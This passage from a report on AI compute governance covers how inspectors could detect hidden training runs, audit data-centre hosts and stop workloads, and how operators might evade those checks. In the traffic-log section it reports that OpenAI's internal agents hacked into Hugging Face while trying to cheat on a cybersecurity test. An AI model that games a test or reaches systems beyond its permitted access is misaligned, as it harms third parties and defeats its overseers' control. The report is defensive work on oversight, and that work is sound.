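Each declared operation could free enough energy for two hidden ones. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the remaining 58% of the time is enough for hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. Kimpson and colleagues stress that a real operator may not be able to reach all these extremes at once, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

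The figure falls to 5.9% if the auditor can also repeat the declared work under known operating conditions and other restrictions apply. The H100s in the account have a peak capacity of 7.7 × 10^26 operations, and 5.9% of that is 4.5 × 10^25. If H100s behaved like the A100, the bound would be much tighter but would still leave room for three diversions of the size in the example.

### Shavit's scheme of logs and repeated training

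*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that would interrupt each AI chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copy the model weights on the chip to the owner's storage. The chip, or a server the inspector trusts, would keep a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights first.

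The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the transcript that accounted for each one. To test a transcript, they would repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and check whether the result was close to the second. They would repeat only selected stretches, since repeating everything would take as much computation as the original run. Repeating 1% of the 90-day run in the account would occupy 1,000 H100s for 90 days.

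Sampling works well against a large diversion. Over 30 days, a chip has about a 95% chance of recording at least one snapshot. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips are training an undeclared model, one randomly chosen chip exposes it with a probability of:

0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 4.8%

Inspecting 48 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot of incriminating weights. The developer would gain nothing by spreading the work across all the chips for 72 minutes a day, because each chip would then have a 14% chance of recording such weights during the month, and 16 inspections would be enough for the same 90% chance.

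Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations at an owner with 100,000 chips would take 771 inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, would take more than 24,000. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to watch for runs of 10^25 operations across a future world stock of ten million chips. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

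These numbers assume that the logs and transcripts are reliable, which was still an unsolved problem. Researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning, the method the transcript test builds on, and a government might spend more on a convincing false transcript than on the training itself. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for it to distinguish a training run from a climate model, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme remains a design, but later proposals have kept its central idea of asking a developer to account for its chips and then repeating a little of the work.

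### Re-running samples of inference

Inference is easier to repeat because each answer is a small, separate piece of work. The host keeps the queries, the answers and the random numbers it used to choose among possible words. An inspector selects some of them, runs the declared model on a trusted machine and compares the results. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

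1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An honest host's answers may not match exactly, however, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many queries it is handling at once. Occasionally the difference changes a word in the answer, and every word after it may then change too.

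*DiFR* (2025) allows for small differences caused by rounding. The inspector replays each query with the host's random numbers, which removes most other reasons for the words to differ, and then checks whether the remaining differences are more than rounding could explain. The paper reports that this detects even subtle errors in how a provider has set up a model. *LLM-42* (2026) removes the differences. Its server generates text at normal speed, recalculates it in batches of a fixed size and withdraws any words that don't match before the user sees them.

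Both methods need close cooperation from the host, because the inspector's software must match the host's in small details. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), some programs don't draw a random number when only one word is possible. If the inspector's program did draw one, its later random numbers would no longer match the host's. Many providers also use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several words for the main model to check, and *DiFR* had not tested its method on this. A host that changed its software every week would have to give the inspector a matching version each time.

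Reproducing answers can show that declared work took place but cannot detect undeclared work on other chips. To look for undeclared work, the auditor would also have to estimate how many chips the answers required.

### Telling training from inference by power

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) try to recognise training directly from the readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. Their data included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 kinds of inference and 19 other programs. Their classifier was right about 98% of the time overall, but only 43% on the hardest disguise. The host's own software reads the chips' readings, so a dishonest host could also replay old ones.

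Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because power dips briefly when the chip regularly stops calculating and updates the weights.

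They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference, using four methods, and tested a detector on each method after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the examples for three of the methods. For the fourth, which mixes small updates with real inference, it caught between 48% and 88%, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are impressive results for such short recordings, but they all come from one chip, and an operator with time to study the detector might find a better disguise.

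A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked what a single meter for the whole facility could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

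That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so they also combined the readings from a whole day, which cut false alarms to roughly one day in a thousand. The best disguise they tried, which varies the amount of work between updates, still failed to hide 87% of runs for a full day. A small test model trained with this disguise also needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the researchers had no measurements from a real one. A server that processes queries in regular batches could have the same rhythm as training. The hidden run also accounted for at least 20% of the AI load in every case tested, so the results don't show whether a facility meter could detect the 5% diversion in the compute account.

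### Checking for anything undeclared

The distinction between training and inference, which all these detectors look for, may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that developers are gaining more from extra computation during inference and from adapting finished models, so a rule that applies only to training could miss important work. Training and inference may also become harder to distinguish with sensors.

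In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a detector could tell when a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. He fitted the detector only to recordings of the supply current of an H200 that was idle or running inference on one small model. Although these recordings included no training, the detector caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of tests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

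One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could instead fit sensors to 59 randomly chosen chips. If 5,000 of the 100,000 had been diverted, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would then receive about seven false alarms an hour and could focus on alarms that lasted.

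The method depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record part of it, the detector raises constant alarms, so they will notice. If the host trains a model while they are recording, the detector may accept training as normal. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold stopped the detector from catching the best-hidden run, without causing extra alarms. He recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and later test the detector with training that resembles what a cheating host might hide.

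An alarm also shows only that the chip ran something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific program. The method suits a site with one tenant and a fixed service better than a cloud with thousands of customers, each of whom would have to declare every program in advance.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several verification methods because no single one covers everything. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and concerns agreements between rival states about projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is as described, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large sites or collections of chips are hidden. The paper identifies six largely independent sources of evidence.

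| Layer | Evidence | Who collects it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's activity | The operator's chips | States may not trust the chips' designers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | Nobody has shown that the data can prove what ran |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements, plus repeated samples of declared work | Sensors and a secure computing cluster | Estimating how much power honest work needs |
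| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Inspectors | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Each government | Other countries cannot easily check it |

If three verification layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. This advantage shrinks if one cause can defeat several layers. For example, a government that controlled a site's staff could coach them for interviews and also let them interfere with the sensors.

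Baker and colleagues think states could, with little preparation, start using the layers that rely on people. They expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and list sensors, tamper-proof server cases and methods of analysis among the things that still need to be developed. The experiments of 2026 cover part of the sensor layer, but they were done on single chips and in simulations, in conditions far from those of an agreement between hostile governments.

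### Tenant confidentiality

Hosts and their customers have good reason to resist these proposals. A training transcript contains data, methods and weights that are among a developer's most valuable assets. Query logs contain users' private messages. A cloud provider that handed either to an inspector would probably break its contracts, and an inspector who took copies away would become a target for thieves.

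Shavit proposed that the developer give inspectors only hashes at first. Later, the two sides would meet at a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the real transcript there. The cluster would confirm that the transcript matched the hashes and repeat the selected training, and the inspectors would leave with only the result. This requires a cluster that two parties who distrust each other can both accept, and Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open challenge.

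Power sensors collect much less, but an inspector's sensor could still be used to steal information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models and even users' text. Sensors that take readings less often reduce the risk, and they found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings.

The SL5 draft causes a more direct conflict, because its protection against spying through the electricity supply could also prevent an inspector's meter outside from getting a useful reading. Kimpson and colleagues raise a similar problem with batteries that smooth a site's power use, which a host may install simply to protect the grid. They propose putting the meter between the battery and the chips. At an SL5 site, that would mean placing an inspector's device inside the shielded area.

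### Hidden sites, false declarations and cost

None of the methods for checking declared chips would find a site that the inspectors don't know about. The 5,000 chips in the example would need only about 7 MW, less than a hundredth of the capacity at New Carlisle, so satellite images might not reveal them. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory to their owners. A registry could start at the plants capable of making suitable chips, which numbered fewer than two dozen in 2023. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without recording them in this way, and the Supermicro allegations show how quickly a registry could become wrong after the first sale. Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

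False declarations are a harder problem, because almost every method starts from what the developer says it did. Proponents want to make a false account expensive to produce and risky. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, so that they cannot later invent an explanation to fit the logs. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Under Kimpson's approach, any undeclared activity would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody could identify what it was.

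The cost depends mainly on how much work the inspectors repeat. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the 90-day run in the account costs about $650 million. Checks that added 1% to that would cost $6.5 million, and checks that added 20% would cost $130 million. Shavit thought developers would find the lower figure much easier to accept, and warned that very strict checks could make states less willing to comply. Developers would also have to store checkpoints of several terabytes each until the inspectors had finished with them. Proponents keep costs down by sampling and by exempting smaller users. Baker and colleagues also favour sensors because operators could add some to existing sites without replacing the chips.

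### Identifying the customer

A host that cannot see what a job computes can still find out who is paying for it. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), providers would report every year on how they and their foreign resellers verify customers, and the department could audit their procedures or exempt them from some requirements. Providers would also report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

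That second duty would apply only to transactions a provider knew about or had deliberately ignored, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A provider that saw only busy chips and paid invoices might truthfully have nothing to report. Someone who wanted 5,000 chips could rent 500 through each of ten companies. Identity checks might reveal that the companies had the same owner, but would not necessarily expose a front company with convincing papers like those Company-1 allegedly had in the Supermicro case.

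The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, so providers had no duty to follow it. It rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked in January. That order had also required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The Remote Access Security Act is also only a bill. The customer checks that do have legal force are narrower. For example, some licences for exporting chips to China require the screening of remote users.

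Even a strict identification law would not expose the undeclared training at the hypothetical site, where the host already knows who its customer is.

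## What a safety auditor of a compute host would need

Checking a customer's identity shows who pays for the chips but not what runs on them, so someone independent would have to examine the host. Lawmakers and AI companies introduced several kinds of independent audit in 2026, but nearly all apply to AI model developers. Those audits involve a host only if it also develops models or if a developer's auditor asks for evidence about the building.

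### Audits that laws and pledges provide

Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

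At Abilene, this duty would fall on OpenAI, not on Oracle, which owns the chips, or Crusoe, which built the halls. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", which could include a landlord's SOC 2 report if OpenAI's plan relied on it. But the Act gives the auditor no right to enter a landlord's building or count the chips there. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement that lists their offices in Illinois, but need not list their data centres.

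The threshold itself is measured in operations. The 100,000 H100s in the compute account would pass 10^26 operations after about 29 days. A developer that left part of a run out of its figures could appear to fall below the threshold, and no auditor would check.

According to DLA Piper (2026), as of July this was the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement, although two members of Congress had released a discussion draft of a federal bill that raised the idea. The firm also notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report.

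California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The June version of AB 1405 allowed the state to investigate registered auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters. Such powers might deter auditors from signing reports they had not checked, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, but data-centre companies would still have no evident duty to hire a registered auditor.

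Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. The controls concern how models behave, such as whether they hack into other systems, so a company could meet every commitment without letting anyone count its chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, all large hosts, did not sign.

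In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the accord. She runs the firm that audited Digital Realty's German buildings and sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter rules. But the article's question of who audits the AI auditors is fair. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn their commitments into law, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

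In the European Union, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help. These powers are stronger than a voluntary pledge, but they too are directed at the model's provider, not at a landlord in Frankfurt that rents space to a cloud provider.

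### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR started at Anthropic in October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use. They are not allowed to see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

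OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access because OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims, including one about whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. None of the claims covers how many chips OpenAI uses or where they are.

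These evaluators could still learn a lot that is relevant to hosts. Someone with access to Anthropic's scheduling tools might notice an undeclared training run. But Anthropic also rents Colossus 1, in Tennessee, from SpaceXAI, and working inside Anthropic does not entitle METR to physically inspect the servers there.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to use if it states how much deception the auditor could have detected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute for AI verification and evaluation. The paper stresses that the cost estimates in the table are rough.

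| Level | Work involved | What the auditor can conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one AI system, relying heavily on the company's word | The system has no glaring problems | Undisclosed training, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computing, and staff interviews | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
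| AAL-3, high | Years, with access to everything and continuous monitoring | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

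At the hypothetical 10,000-chip site, the developer trains an undeclared model on 4,000 chips at night. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the statement that all the chips answer queries. An AAL-2 auditor would read a sample of allocation records and could find the training if the developer had recorded it carelessly. An AAL-3 auditor should find it unless the developer and the host had both tampered with the monitoring. An AAL-4 auditor would also account for such tampering.

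Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable when they published the paper in January. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The scheme covers developers and excludes companies that only host the training service customers use to adapt a model. But one of its three main subjects is computing hardware, including how much a developer has, how secure it is and what it is used for. At the lower levels, an auditor has to take computing figures largely on trust, so an auditor who wants to reach the higher levels needs evidence from the host.

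### The evidence schedule

The table below lists that evidence for a site like the hypothetical one. In the last column, "source" means a published rule, standard or study already contains the test, at least in outline. "Inference" means the test follows from gaps in those documents, but none of them prescribes it for hosts. All the frequencies are inferences.

| Subject | What existing documents supply | What is missing | Test | Frequency | Remaining doubt | Basis |
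|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and ownership | Buildings within the scope of a SOC 2 report; site descriptions in export applications | A complete list of halls, owners and subtenants | Match leases and electricity contracts to a walk through every room | At the start, then for each new hall or lease | A site held through an unrelated company | Inference |
| Chip inventory | The host's list; half-yearly accounts under US export rules | Proof that the listed machines are genuine | Have randomly chosen servers sign a new number while offline, and compare their keys with the maker's sales records | Every quarter | Chips that someone else bought for the host | Source for the accounts, inference for the offline test |
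| Chip location | Network-delay evidence in some export applications | The building each chip is in | Time signed replies from every registered chip; check seals on visits | Daily, with seals at each visit | A move to the hall next door, or a stolen key | Source for timing, inference for seals |
| Firmware and management network | Signed start-up measurements from some servers | Measurements from switches and management controllers | Compare measurements with an approved list; try to reach the controllers from a tenant's server | At each restart; break-in test twice a year | Flaws in approved firmware, or a physical attack | Source for measurements, inference for the break-in test |
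| Physical access | SOC 2 tests of badges, doors and visitor logs | Attempts to get in, and a log of equipment leaving | Try an expired badge; reconcile the gate log with the inventory | Twice a year, unannounced | An insider with a valid badge | Inference |
| Staff and contractors | Vetting policies and reviews of suppliers | A list of everyone who can touch or log in to a server | Trace names from the gate log to an employer, a work order and a background check; interview staff privately | Yearly, and when a contractor changes | Bribed or coached staff | Source for interviews, inference for tracing |
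| Outbound traffic | The host's own network records | A log that neither host nor tenant can alter unnoticed | Compare an independent counter on each external link with their logs | Continuous | Encrypted content, or a drive that someone carries out | Inference |
| Workload totals | Chip-hours on bills, and power readings | A reliable account of what the chips computed | Compare declared work with chip-hours and power, then repeat samples of it | Monthly, with repeats at random | Diversion of a few per cent | Source |
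| Shutdown procedure | Recovery plans and generator tests | Evidence that someone can stop a workload and keep it stopped | Time a drill in a hall the auditor chooses | Twice a year | A copy running at another site | Inference |
| Incident records | Exceptions in SOC 2 reports; incident reports from developers | The host's original alarms and repair tickets | Pick alarms from the independent log and ask for the matching tickets | Quarterly, and after a serious incident | Events that triggered no alarm | Source for reviewing incidents, inference for the matching |

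The order of the first two rows matters because a host could take the auditor straight to its best hall, where every chip passes the inventory test, while 2,000 others run in a hall that is missing from the list. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AI systems, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Leases and electricity bills come from other companies, so they are a better place to start than the host's own site plan.

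Several rows also become more useful in combination. Suppose that the hypothetical site has 1,250 servers at the start of a quarter, and that the gate log records 60 arriving and 45 leaving. The auditor should find:

1,250 + 60 − 45 = 1,265 servers

If only 1,165 are there, then 100 were removed without an entry in the log. The auditor needs both the count and the log to discover this, and can then look up who was on duty and ask for the camera footage before the host deletes it.

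### Traffic logs beyond the tenant's reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Agents that can break into another company might also be able to alter records on their own developer's machines, so an auditor needs a traffic log that the tenant and its models cannot reach.

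The host could keep this log, since it often runs the network, but it might be protecting the tenant, or the two might be the same company. To guard against this, the logging device could send the auditor a short fingerprint of the log every hour. The log would stay at the site, and if someone later deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprints. This would not help if someone had tampered with the device beforehand, so the auditor would also have to inspect and seal it.

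The log should record where data goes as well as how much leaves the site. Suppose the hypothetical site serves 100,000 users at once and sends each of them 200 bytes per second. It sends out 20 megabytes per second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. A thief who copied a one-terabyte model in a day would increase that day's traffic by 58%, which would be hard to miss. Spread over 90 days, the same theft would add only 0.6% to daily traffic, and an ordinary change in demand could hide it. An attack on another company might involve even less data. Repeated connections to an unfamiliar address would be a better clue to either than total traffic.

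### Stopping a workload

A safety auditor also has to know whether anyone can stop a misbehaving model, or a training run that a government has ordered the developer to end. Data-centre standards are mostly about preventing shutdowns. In a Tier IV building, the computers keep running when one power path fails, so someone who wanted to stop them quickly would have to know which switches to use.

Three companies could stop a run at the hypothetical site. The developer can cancel the job, the cloud provider can shut down its servers through their management controllers, and the landlord can cut the power. Cancelling the job is quickest but depends on the developer, whose model is causing the problem. Cutting the power works whatever the software does, though it may affect other tenants in a shared building. None of these is enough if someone can then restart the run from a checkpoint, so the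 procedure must also specify who controls the checkpoints.

A drill would show whether the companies can stop a running model when ordered to. The auditor could choose a hall of 1,000 chips, give the order, and measure how long the hall's power takes to fall to its idle level. At $3 per chip-hour, four idle hours would cost $12,000 in lost rental. The drill could not show whether the developer had a second copy of the model running elsewhere.

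### Incidents that nobody has to report

The Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose weights were stolen from a rented hall might therefore have no duty to report the theft under that definition, and the hall's owner would have no duty under the Act.

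The auditor should ask for the host's unfiltered records. A host's summary might list two security incidents in a quarter in which its guards and technicians recorded 300 alarms. Most of those alarms will have come from doors held open or failed fans. The auditor can choose 30 of the alarms and check what staff did about each. If six have no matching ticket, the host may not know how many incidents it had.

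### Unannounced visits and samples

Hosts will usually prefer to agree a date for a visit, so that someone is free to escort the auditor. That is reasonable for reading documents or testing a generator, but it also gives a dishonest host time to prepare. The undeclared training at the hypothetical site runs for eight hours on ninety nights, or 720 hours of the year. If an auditor makes twelve visits at random times, the chance that at least one coincides with the training is:

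1 − (1 − 720 ÷ 8,760)^12 ≈ 64%

If all twelve visits take place on random dates during the hours of the night when the job runs, the chance that at least one coincides with it rises to 97%. An auditor whose contract allows visits only in office hours would never be there while the job was running. Even at night, the developer could cancel the job while a guard checked the auditor's passport. A right to surprise visits therefore needs a limit on how long the host can keep the auditor waiting, and a sealed power sensor that keeps recording during the wait.

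Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections of physical facilities only at AAL-4. For a host, these inspections would be worthwhile at lower levels too, because visiting a building requires much less new technology than the other AAL-4 checks. The Illinois law does not mention unannounced visits, and it lets the developer require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises.

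The auditor should also choose which machines, people and records to sample, for the reasons the dummy servers showed. A host that chooses the interviewees can leave out the technician who saw something odd. The auditor could pick names from the gate log, including contractors on the night shift, and talk to them without a manager in the room.

### Rights down the hosting chain

A developer can give an auditor only the rights it has. At the hypothetical site, it could share its code and logs, but the auditor would need the cloud provider's permission to open a server and the landlord's to enter the plant rooms. The landlord's guards might work for another company, whose contract may not require them to answer an auditor's questions.

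Each contract would therefore have to require the next company to grant the auditor the same rights. The developer could require this of the cloud provider, which would require it of its landlord, and so on. These terms are much easier to get before the companies sign than afterwards. Under a 15-year lease like the one reported at Abilene, a landlord that had not initially agreed to inspections could refuse them until about 2040.

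Governments could speed this up by tying the rights to something hosts want. US export rules already make site visits a condition of authorisation to receive chips. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in government purchasing, and a purchasing contract could extend them to every site that runs the service. A tenant would still have to persuade a landlord that has no interest in government customers or export licences, perhaps by paying a higher rent.

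Some companies will refuse an auditor's requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor treat a refusal without good reason as evidence against the company, as financial auditors may do. If a host refuses, the report should at least name the hall as unverified, which would be more honest than carving it out of the audit's scope.

### Who sees the secrets

A host audit involves sensitive information about customers, chips and defences. According to Clubic, Anthropic regards details of its computing power as a commercial secret, and a compute account consists largely of such details. The Illinois law lets a developer stop its auditor from copying documents or taking notes. Such restrictions protect secrets but make it hard for the auditor to tell whether the company has changed a record since the last visit. The auditor could keep a fingerprint of each document and leave the document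 at the site.

Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the audit team's work so that only a few members see the most sensitive material. The person who counts chips at the hypothetical site doesn't need to know which model the chips run. A second person could compare the workload records on a computer that never leaves the building and pass on only the totals.

The right to publish has been more contentious. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what their embedded evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports from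 evaluators it has not worked with before.

Hosts have a stronger case for redacting some details, since describing a weak door would help a burglar. But an auditor could omit the door's location and still publish that the site failed its access test. METR's terms at Anthropic would work well here, because METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

### Auditors' skills and pay

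Few people are ready to audit a compute host. Malackowski and Malackowski write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The Act requires an auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety, but such experts may never have seen a management controller. A host audit would also need people who can read firmware measurements, fit power sensors and test a building's defences. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Firms already test computer and physical security, so those specialists should be easier to find than AI safety experts.

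An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the arrangement raises a further concern because the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

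NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies. One reason is that evaluators have so few companies to work for. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of leading AI developers could always stay below that. An auditor of hosts would have more potential clients, so it could more easily afford to lose one.

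A government could also choose the auditor and collect the fee. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a similar levy on hosts could pay for inspections. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above. A levy would remove the host's influence over the auditor, but it would mean trusting the government to appoint competent firms.

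### Cost, secrecy and security

A large site could afford these audits and tests. At $3 per chip-hour, the hypothetical site earns about $263 million a year if it rents out every chip all the time. A $4 million audit, in line with the estimate for AAL-3, would take 1.5% of that, and testing ten servers for a whole day would cost less than $6,000 in lost rental. A host with 300 chips would earn less than $8 million a year and could not pay for the same audit. It would make sense to exempt small hosts from most of the schedule, provided that someone checks that several small hosts are not parts of a large one.

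Customer confidentiality is a more difficult objection. A cloud provider may have thousands of tenants, including hospitals and banks, that never agreed to an audit. An auditor could leave most of them alone by asking for detailed records only from tenants that use more than a certain number of chips, and accepting totals for the rest. But a tenant might split a large job among many accounts, so the auditor would need some right to examine the records behind the totals. The host would have to tell customers this before they signed up, and some might choose another host.

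The security objection deserves the most weight, because spies would have good reason to target an auditor who can enter every hall and see every log. AI companies have similar concerns about embedded evaluators. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A host can reduce the risk without refusing the audit. It could vet a pool of inspectors in advance and still let them arrive unannounced. Guards could escort them, as the SL5 draft requires for technicians without the highest clearance, and search them for storage devices on the way out. Power sensors could send their readings out through one-way links like those in RAND's inference design. Even with these precautions, more people would have knowledge of the site than before. But without an audit, a site that follows the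 SL5 draft may have only its own security officer's word that its defences work, and an outside team might find a weakness before a spy uses it.

The host and the auditor will have to settle some conflicts during construction. If they agree on where to put an SL5 site's power sensor only after the building is finished, the host may have to cut a new opening in the shielding to connect it.
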